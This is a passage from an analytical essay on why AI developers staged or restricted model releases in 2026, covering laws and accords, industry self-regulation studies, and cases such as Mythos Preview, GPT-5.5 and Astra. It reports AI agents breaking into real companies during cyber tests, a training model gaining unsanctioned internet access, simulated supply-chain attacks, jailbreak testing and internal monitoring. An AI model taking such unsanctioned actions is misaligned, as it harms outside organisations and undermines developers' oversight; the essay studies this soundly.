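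Both interventions worked only because the companies hosted their models. Most leading open models come from Chinese developers, who are also outside American jurisdiction. Such pressure therefore widens the gap between closed and open developers. It explains less of the difference among closed developers, unless officials treat them differently, as they may have done in July. Musk announced the public release of his company's Grok 4.5 the day after GPT-5.6 became generally available, and Reuters did not report a restricted preview beforehand. Officials may have thought Grok 4.5 less dangerous, or reviewed it without publicity.

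### What laws and accords require about release

General rules have so far required less than officials demanded in June. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a requirement. Companies sign it voluntarily, as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signers agree to put a model on the market only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable, and otherwise to restrict, withhold or withdraw it. The Code also lists staged access among the safeguards they could use. A developer could limit its API to vetted users, widen access as monitoring results come in, or hold back the weights at first. This is close to the definition of staged deployment, but the Code does not require it.

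Mistral signed the Code, and its plan to release Large 4 through the API first and publish the weights last followed that suggestion closely. Unfinished training could explain the order on its own, but the Code gives a developer without a published framework another reason to release a model that way. Signing is a poor guide to a company's general caution. Meta refused to sign, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these provisions.

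California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The framework must explain how the company uses its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, but the law does not require any developer to stage, delay or withhold deployment. Developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use, which almost nobody else asks them about.

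The duty to follow one's own framework matters most for staged deployment. A company now breaks the law if it ignores a release condition in its framework, but not if it never wrote one, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep frameworks vague. The law also requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing a framework, though Zhu's figures for 2026 don't clearly show that silent revision has stopped. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than the invented company in the earlier example would lose from four hours of delay. Publicity and the risk of other lawsuits probably deter companies more than the fine.

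The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has less legal force but a wider membership, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signing it. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of those measures sets a condition for releasing a model. An auditor could still make a difference by checking whether a company had kept to its own release conditions, if the company had any and let the auditor publish the findings.

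### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Other industries have had voluntary schemes for longer, and in some of them researchers can measure what the members did. Nash finds that American trade associations' environmental codes appear in industries that citizens and governments regard as unsafe or untrustworthy. AI developers today are in much the same position as chemical companies were after the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

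The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989. Every member of its main trade association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies should have but not how far to cut pollution. Companies assessed their own progress each year, nobody outside had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. Today's frontier safety frameworks are much like Responsible Care in all these respects.

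King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, tested whether members polluted less. They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then, for each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit:

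relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for that size, branch and year

A plant with a positive score is dirtier than its peers. The average of a company's plant scores, weighted by plant size, shows how well the company manages its plants, regardless of what it makes.

Larger, better-known and more specialised chemical companies were more likely to join, which makes sense because they had most to lose from the industry's bad name. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were also more likely to join, as were companies in the dirtier branches. After that, King and Lenox compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year. A negative figure means that members improved more slowly:

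| Comparison | Difference for members | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, members against non-members | −0.045 | 0.014 |
| Companies, each compared with itself over time | −0.070 | 0.040 |
| Plants, members against non-members | −0.021 | 0.008 |
| Plants, each compared with itself over time | −0.009 | 0.021 |

The comparisons between members and non-members are statistically significant, but those that compare a company or plant with itself over time are not. The comparisons over time remove any lasting differences between companies that the data don't capture, but they rely only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore urge caution about saying that the programme slowed its members down. They are more confident that it did not speed them up.

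The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly reductions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' were only about 2 points larger. The programme may have shifted outside pressure onto companies that hadn't joined, or members may have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier at the start. The study also can't show whether members had fewer accidents, which would be the closer parallel with AI.

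King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a member to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They suggest that voluntary schemes need sanctions from well-informed outsiders. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later adds the need for impartial checks on compliance and says the study helped to change Responsible Care. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to a reply in Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

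The parallel with AI holds in part. The developers with the most dangerous models were the first to publish frameworks, just as companies in the most polluting branches of the chemical industry were more likely to join Responsible Care. But there is little sign that the most careless developers were quick to publish. DeepSeek and Mistral, near the bottom of the safety rankings, published no frameworks, though those rankings partly reward publishing them. A larger problem is that AI has no equivalent of the emissions register. King and Lenox could judge companies by their recorded emissions rather than their promises, but nobody can yet check developers' decisions about who gets a model in the same way.

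### Self-regulation under a regulator's eye

Nobody checked whether companies complied with Responsible Care, but later research examined voluntary commitments by companies that a regulator was also monitoring. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to find and report their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitment, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

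A related paper by Toffel and Short, summarised in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), found that plants that committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and that regulators reduced their scrutiny of them. The paper found evidence of both effects only at plants with clean records.

The plants in these studies were under a regulator with inspectors and decades of case law, and AI developers have nothing comparable. The finding about threats is also hard to apply, because surveillance and threats tend to come from the same officials. With those reservations, the studies suggest that an accord signed by every company will change behaviour least at the companies that most need to change. They also suggest that OpenAI is more likely to continue Trusted Access for Cyber, which it began before any official is known to have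 asked for it, than to repeat the GPT-5.6 preview once the government stops asking for such previews.

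## Dangerous capabilities and accidents as triggers

When the US government intervened in June 2026, models had recently become good at attacking computer systems. Developers may have been reacting to the same change. On this view, a company stages a release when tests find a dangerous ability or when something goes wrong, and its owners, leaders and history matter little. A trigger is a test result or accident that comes shortly before a decision and prompts it.

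If dangerous capabilities and accidents explain staged deployment, companies with equally dangerous models should release them in similar ways, and a company should change its practice soon after an accident. If institutions explain it instead, companies should release even similar models differently, and each should keep its practice until its owners, leaders or rules change.

Frameworks already treat some test results as triggers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High threshold for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and a Critical threshold for models that could open new ones. The framework requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before deploying it. For a Critical model, OpenAI must do so during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

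Anthropic's safety levels worked similarly. A model at the third level could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. Infobae reports that if Anthropic couldn't protect such a model in time, its policy was to deliberately weaken the model or postpone its release. The short delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 fits the trigger explanation, since a safety warning started it and a reassuring test result ended it.

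### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the model's skill at attacking software to training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for security work.

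Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic also measured how often its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. In the results Willison quotes, Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, a benchmark of skill at exploiting real software flaws, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. The new model may therefore seem to a company to have crossed a threshold or just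 improved, depending on which test the company looks at.

Anthropic gave the model to members of a new scheme, Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It reasoned that other developers would soon have models this capable and some might be less careful, so defenders should find and fix flaws first. It also said it would need safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs before it could offer such models widely. It planned to try these safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

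The DeepLearning.AI article compares the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both. It points out that Anthropic had little to lose by waiting while its model outperformed its rivals' models. It notes that 99% of the flaws had not been fixed and that Anthropic had not reported how many it had validated.

Willison thought the caution was warranted, though he agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release creates buzz. He found the fix in OpenBSD's public code and confirmed that the surrounding lines were about as old as Anthropic had claimed. He also quoted the maintainers of Linux and curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who had noticed a sudden rise in good security reports written with AI. Their experience is independent evidence that models in general had become better at finding flaws, though it is weaker evidence about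 Mythos Preview itself.

### The split into Fable and Mythos

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would widen access by adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing. The original group had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later, Anthropic released a successor model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners.

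Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, Anthropic said at the launch. In Fable 5, classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers any requests they flag. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) adds that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions never switched to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 answers the cybersecurity requests itself. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version that would answer questions about biology and chemistry but still block cyberattacks.

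The public therefore got a Mythos-class model nine weeks after Anthropic had withheld the first one. The safeguards had improved but the model's capabilities were no weaker, so capabilities can't by themselves explain who gets access. To be plausible, the trigger explanation has to be about the danger that remains after safeguards, which depends partly on how much a company has invested in them.

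Anthropic's release of Fable 5 meets the three conditions for staged deployment better than GPT-2's did. Anthropic said in April what had to improve, and in June it published evidence of improvement. It had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. However, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic released the model anyway, arguing that nobody can rule out such tricks completely. It said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

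The same launch included staging that had nothing to do with safety. Anthropic expected very high demand, so it included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay extra until Anthropic had enough computing power.

### Mythos Preview compared with GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI gave both models the same tests, so the two cases are the closest available comparison of how different companies treated similar abilities.

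AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes two "cyber ranges", simulated attacks on small company networks in which the model starts with a foothold and nobody defends the network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range. On AISI's separate, shorter tasks, six of which would take a human expert at least eight hours, the two models performed almost equally well.

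| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First release outside the company | 7 April 2026, to about 50 organisations | 23 April 2026, to the public |
| 32-step range | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Second range | 3 of 10 (newer version) | Not completed |
| Six longest short-form tasks, with a cap on how much text the model processes | All six, every time | Five of six, every time |
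| Vetted users | Everyone with access | Those who want fewer refusals |

GPT-5.5 solved the sixth task too, on every attempt, once AISI removed the cap.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that before releasing GPT-5.5, the company tested it for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. OpenAI then released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards to date, and kept the most permissive versions for vetted defenders. Even so, within three weeks of Anthropic giving a model to about 50 organisations, OpenAI made a roughly comparable one available to anybody. This difference favours institutional explanations over ones based on triggers.

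Ten runs per model are too few to establish that Mythos Preview was better, or to rule out that it was much better. If the two models were equally good and completed nine of the twenty runs between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more runs about 37% of the time.

AISI also tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which did better than the one in its first report. Anthropic made its decision before those results existed. If the earlier version was closer to GPT-5.5, the two companies' decisions look even harder to explain by capability. But Anthropic's main worry was the model's skill at finding unknown flaws and turning them into attacks, and a range with no defenders tests only part of that skill. GPT-5.5 may have been further behind on the parts the range doesn't test.

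The difference in safeguards matters most. OpenAI had been vetting security professionals since the winter, while Anthropic said in April that it still had to develop the safeguards it needed. Two equally cautious companies could therefore have made opposite decisions about the same model, because only one had a way to handle dangerous requests. Price may also have played a part. After the free credits, Anthropic charged more than twice as much for Mythos Preview as it later did for Mythos 5, and a company loses less revenue by restricting a model that few customers would pay for.

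By 9 June both companies offered a public model that refused or diverted dangerous cyber requests, and a less restricted version for vetted defenders. The most likely explanation is that similar dangers led both to this arrangement, while differences between the companies affected how soon they reached it. But they could also have learned it from each other, and two companies are too few to tell.

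Developers of open models will provide another test. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that lag persists, open models should match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November 2026. Until a developer has a model that capable, its practice of publishing weights for everyone is consistent with both explanations. Mistral's release of Large 4 suggests that it is indifferent to the threshold, but the model may be much less capable than Mythos Preview.

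### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI already had safeguards tied to thresholds before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company was treating the model as High in both cybersecurity and biology when it released it to the public on 9 July. OpenAI also monitored some internal use. For GPT-5.5, it had replayed its staff's real coding sessions in a simulator and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It found grade 3 in 0.01% of cases and grade 4 in none, and took this as evidence that the model was unlikely to misbehave severely inside the company.

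The break-in involved a different model, one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's practice then changed quickly:

- After the break-in, it stopped running its frontier models in research systems for any work that could execute code or reach the internet. It later let this work resume case by case.
- On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It extended its new monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.
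- Later that month it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.
- On 20 September a model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on a Chinese technology site.
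- On 18 November it published new safety requirements for every stage from training to release.

These measures required more computing power and could interrupt research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power OpenAI needed to run the monitored models. Staff also had to pause an activity after a serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that researchers would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new standards.

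OpenAI had the same board structure, chief executive and investors in August as in June, so none of those can explain the change. This is the best evidence for the trigger explanation. The break-in and the finding about Astra came within a few weeks of each other, which makes it harder to tell which trigger mattered. OpenAI said it was tightening its standards as its models improved, not only responding to the break-in, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The details partly support that explanation, though a company might prefer it anyway because it sounds more deliberate. The first halt in the research systems followed the break-in, but OpenAI justified its strictest controls by Astra's possible abilities.

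OpenAI then released Astra in steps. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The rollout began two days later with a limited set of organisations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get access "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the model's full abilities for a small group of testers.

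OpenAI planned to restrict access to Astra for only a few days, although Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6, which had been limited to about 20 partners for 13 days at the government's request. A few days give the first users little time to find a problem that would stop the next step, so Astra's general release only weakly meets the third condition for staged deployment. The restriction on Astra's cyber abilities is a more serious form of staging because it has no announced end. OpenAI had also taken much of its precaution earlier, by pausing internal work on Astra.

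AISI later reported, on 28 September, that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so ordinary users were unlikely to see such behaviour at that rate.

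### The November requirements

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Throughout training, it asks for stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended.

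OpenAI's protections change as access to a model widens. During research, OpenAI can't yet trust the model, so it relies on isolation and monitoring and trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use a model for practical work, its behaviour and the controls around it matter more. OpenAI monitors all internal use that involves tools. IT之家 reports that it has also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

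This is OpenAI's fullest written commitment to staged deployment. Unlike most frameworks, it covers the steps before release, probably because the July accident happened at one of them. OpenAI cites its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the approach, and accepts that the requirements slow its releases. But it doesn't say what result would fail a review, and it says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions, so OpenAI can decide when the group does so.

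### How Anthropic, Google and Meta responded

OpenAI's accident turned out to be one of several. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from three other developers, all during tests of the models' cyber abilities.

| Company | What its model did | How the public learned of it | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents about a week later | Pauses in training, wider monitoring, a review at each stage |
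| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result on 30 July | Pauses in some testing and training |
| Meta | Broke into another company | Reports in early August | Blamed a misconfiguration in tests by an outside firm, Irregular |
| Google | Broke into three companies in May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal* | No publicly known change to its releases |

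These companies have different owners, leaders and business strategies, but their AI models did much the same thing. During a routine cyber test by AISI, a government body that sells no products, agents also took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done so. Accidents like these therefore seem to result more from the models' capabilities and weak test environments than from any one company's culture.

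The responses differed much more than the accidents did. Anthropic announced its findings nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that a rival's accident can prompt a company to look for its own. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. This response was similar to OpenAI's but smaller.

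Anthropic's later measures fit the trigger explanation less well, since Amodei said no specific incident prompted the November training delay. Scripps News reports that Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. This adds a step to internal deployment, but a fixed wait is staging only in Solaiman's weaker sense unless Anthropic would also extend it after a bad result.

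Google fits the trigger explanation least well. Its accident came before OpenAI's, so any effect should have been visible by the summer. Google disclosed the accident four months after it happened, and 13 days after the disclosure it introduced the first of its rapid Gemini 4 releases. It may have made its tests safer without saying so, and it planned a restricted version of Gemini for trusted defenders. But exposure may be a stronger trigger than the accident itself. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion, so OpenAI faced questions from the start, while nobody outside Google asked about its accident for months.

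It is unclear whether Meta became more careful after its accident. The company published the weights of Muse Glimmer in the same month that the accident became known, which suggests it did not. But in September Zuckerberg reported a delay to another Muse model, and the accident may have contributed to that delay.

The accidents also differed in scale, which explains some of the variation in the developers' responses. OpenAI called its accident "unprecedented", and a company has less reason to stop training when it can blame one badly configured test. Still, the same type of event led to months of changes at one developer and no visible change at another.

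### Who decides what counts as a trigger

Defenders of institutional explanations reply that companies largely create their own triggers. A threshold can prompt a decision only if somebody has set it, tested for it and reported the result, and in most cases the company does all three.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself met this standard. Persuasion did not, so OpenAI moved it out of the framework and dealt with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. As a result, no level of persuasive ability can trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI also listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards for further research, without setting thresholds. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fifteen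 months later behaved in ways much like both.

Other companies used different triggers. METR notes that xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical test scores, unlike most developers, and that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasised risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes. The same model could therefore trigger restrictions at OpenAI but not at Cohere.

Test results also depend on how many tokens, or small pieces of text, a model is allowed to use. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter tasks so that it can compare results over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. On its ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks the models would probably do better with more. A developer that sets a low limit could therefore conclude in good faith that its model is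 below a threshold, when a test with a higher limit might put the same model above it.

People still have to act on a test result, and OpenAI's leadership can reject what its safety group recommends. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, just as its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, many of which dated from 2023. It said it was making the safeguards stricter, but a company that can rewrite its thresholds when its models are about to reach them, or already have, can also loosen them.

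This reply is convincing for abilities that develop gradually or that only the developer tests for, but less so for large jumps. Under any reasonable threshold, Mythos Preview's 181 successful attacks on Firefox would have looked different from the two that came before. Companies also have little control over triggers that outsiders can observe. AISI tests competing developers' models on its ranges, and Hugging Face found the July intrusion before OpenAI had told anyone about it.

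## The limits of explaining adoption by prior conditions

If companies set their own thresholds, then their owners, leaders and histories still matter even when a test result prompts a decision. These features are prior conditions, meaning that they were in place before the release they are meant to explain. A short argument suggests that they can't be the whole explanation:

1. A trait that stays constant can't by itself explain a change within one company.
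2. Companies changed how they release models during 2026, while many of their traits stayed constant.
3. So fixed traits are at most part of the explanation.

The argument is valid, but both premises need qualifying, and it applies only to changes within a company. OpenAI's nonprofit origins could still help explain why it stages more releases than xAI, even if they can't explain why OpenAI became stricter between June and August 2026.

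### Whether a constant trait can explain a change

A constant trait can produce a change if its effects accumulate. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 to everyone in June. Its attitude to risk may have been the same in both months, while its staff improved the safeguards until they were good enough. But in that case the safeguards changed, so the premise that a constant trait cannot by itself explain a change still holds.

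A more serious reply is that traits govern how a company responds to a trigger. Suppose that a company restricts a model whenever the danger left after safeguards exceeds what the company will tolerate. With an invented scale of danger and two invented companies, the results look like this:

| Danger left after safeguards | Company A tolerates 3 | Company B tolerates 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Releases to everyone | Releases to everyone |
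| 4 | Restricts | Releases to everyone |
| 7 | Restricts | Restricts |

Both companies change their behaviour as models become more dangerous, though neither changes its tolerance. The increase in danger explains these changes, and the difference in tolerance explains why the companies behave differently at level 4. At levels 2 and 7, that difference has no effect. The share of release decisions that a trait explains therefore depends on how dangerous the models are.

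*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer, 2009) draws a similar distinction for historical change. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on what people can do, and productive conditions then determine how cases differ. The accidents of 2026 might have been permissive conditions, since they made it easier to justify stopping work, and each company's traits might then have determined how it responded. That would fit OpenAI's and Google's different responses to their break-ins, though OpenAI was also under more outside pressure.

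The reply is weak because anyone can invent a tolerance after seeing the decision. If Company B restricts a model at level 4, a defender of the theory can say that the company's tolerance was lower than people thought. To test the theory, a researcher would have to estimate the tolerance from earlier releases and then predict the next one. OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.5 in April suggests a fairly high tolerance, given its safeguards. That tolerance would have predicted a public release for GPT-5.6 too, but OpenAI began with about 20 partners. The theory can explain the difference only by including the government's request.

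### Whether companies changed while their traits did not

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI's conduct changed more than its policy did. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, called the limited release contrary to previous rollouts. But according to *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners*, Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

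OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in supports the second premise better, though only over one summer. The company tightened its controls within weeks, under the same chief executive and with the same nonprofit in control. The premise holds less clearly at other companies, where more changed at once. Meta closed its leading models after setting up a new laboratory under a new head, and Anthropic paused general releases eleven days after its shares began trading. Leaders' beliefs may not be fixed either, since Altman sounded more worried after the break-in than before it.

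Comparing a company with its own past is still a good method. Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, recommends comparing one country at different times because this usually holds more constant than comparing two similar countries. His example is a study of Germany under the Weimar and Bonn republics. He adds that the control is never perfect, because a country is not really the same at different times. The same problem applies to AI developers, which can change much faster than countries.

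### Sixteen combinations and twelve companies

Lijphart described the main difficulty of comparing a few cases as "many variables, small number of cases". An experimenter can assign people to groups at random, and a statistician with thousands of cases can compare those that differ in only one respect, but a researcher with a dozen cases soon runs out of cases that match closely enough to compare this way.

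A company may or may not earn most of its revenue from AI, have someone outside management who can stop a release, have a leader who publicly favours caution, and already have a system for vetting users. These four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways. Twelve companies have published a frontier safety framework, so at least four combinations have no company in them. The other explanations would add more factors, and six factors can combine in 64 ways.

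The shortage is worse than it appears from those totals. Even if each of the twelve companies had a different combination of conditions, and we knew perfectly whether each one stages its releases, we would know nothing about the four combinations that no company had. A company with any of those four might or might not stage its releases, so 2⁴ = 16 rules would fit all twelve companies without an error. If the companies had only six combinations among them, ten would be empty and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules would fit.

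With so few companies, a trait can also easily match adoption by coincidence. Of the five leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic have the best-documented records of staged deployment. There are ten ways to pick two companies out of five, so if exactly two companies share an irrelevant trait, there is a one in ten chance that they are OpenAI and Anthropic. With seven such traits, independent of each other, the chance that these two companies share at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

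Lijphart suggests four remedies, and all of them help a little:

- *Find more cases.* A researcher could count releases instead of companies. This helps in studying triggers, which differ from one model to the next. It helps much less with fixed traits, because ten releases by Anthropic still show only one kind of ownership.
- *Combine factors.* Merging protective governance and cautious founders into "safety-minded origins" leaves more companies in each group, but then nobody can tell which of the two mattered.
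- *Compare similar cases.* Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out sixteen days apart with roughly comparable cyber abilities. That makes them a good pair, though their developers differ in several ways at once.
- *Concentrate on a few key factors.* This requires a theory good enough to say which factors matter, and the theories in this field make conflicting predictions.

Lijphart also warns against giving too much weight to one contrary case. Musk has warned about AI for years while his company has done little visible staging. This counts much less against the idea that worried leaders tend to stage their releases than against the idea that they always do. Nobody would drop a hypothesis over one exception among thousands of companies, but that mistake is easier to make with only five, because one exception is then a fifth of the evidence.

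### Cases chosen by their outcome

Studying only the cases where developers delayed models can mislead researchers about why developers delay them. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives an example from research on economic growth. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid growth often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had controlled their workers tightly, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour contributes to growth, without checking whether slow-growing countries also repressed it.

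Geddes scored labor repression in developing countries from 1, where unions were free, to 4, where governments banned or completely controlled unions or violence against workers was severe. She compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among the East Asian countries, but only 7% across the larger sample, where growth was slightly lower in countries with more repression. Choosing countries by region had much the same effect as choosing them by growth, because East Asia was growing unusually fast.

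News coverage skews the record of AI releases because it reports delays, but when a release goes ahead on schedule, it covers only the model. Amodei was in charge when Anthropic held back the first Claude, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos, which makes his caution look like the deciding factor. But he was also in charge when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and on many earlier occasions with no reported delay. The same problem affects explanations based on triggers, such as a model's ability to attack computer systems. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra were all good at this and went to a limited group first, but GPT-5.5 was good at it too and went to the public.

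A full list of releases would help, but researchers would first have to investigate each one. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* argues for reconsidering the rule against choosing cases by outcome, and discusses settings where establishing the outcome takes substantial research. Staged deployment is such a setting. Studying known delays is a reasonable way to learn how delays happen, but not to estimate how often a given cause produces one.

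The definition of the outcome also matters. Collier and Mahoney (1996) observe in *Insights and Pitfalls* that debates about selection bias sometimes stall over disagreements and misunderstandings about the dependent variable, the outcome a study tries to explain. GPT-5.5 is a negative case if the outcome is "the public had to wait for the model", but a positive one if the outcome is "the developer restricted the dangerous abilities". A sample could therefore be biased for one question and acceptable for the other.

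### Causes that are hard to separate

Some causes are hard to separate because they occur in the same companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on AI for their income, have a body outside management with some formal power, and had founders who worried about dangerous AI. They also employ the largest shares of signatories to the July letter. If both stage more releases than Meta, the comparison can't show which of these features matters. A company with only some of them would be more informative. Google comes closest, because it has powerful models without a comparable outside body, but it also has advertising revenue and a much larger business to protect.

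Reverse causation is a particular problem for safety frameworks. A framework is supposed to determine how a company releases a model, but a company can also change the framework to suit a planned release. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security requirement shortly before it applied the third safety level to a new model. Meta loosened its promise about high-risk models in the month it released Muse Spark. A dataset with one row per company would show both as releases that complied with policy, though the planned releases may have partly shaped the policies.

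Different causes can also lead to the same outcome. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because it judged the model too dangerous for the safeguards it had, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because the government asked. A researcher looking for a condition that preceded both decisions and was absent elsewhere might wrongly reject both causes, because each operated in only one case. There was no government request before Mythos Preview, and OpenAI would have preferred a wider release of GPT-5.6.

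Finally, the companies influence one another. Lijphart mentions this difficulty, which anthropologists call Galton's problem. If two societies share a custom because one learned it from the other, they aren't independent evidence of what causes it. Altman promised access for outside evaluators in reply to Amodei, so their two promises are closer to one observation than to two. Seven of the twelve frameworks appeared in February 2025 because of the same summit, so even a sample of twelve contains fewer than twelve independent decisions.

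### Where to stop going back

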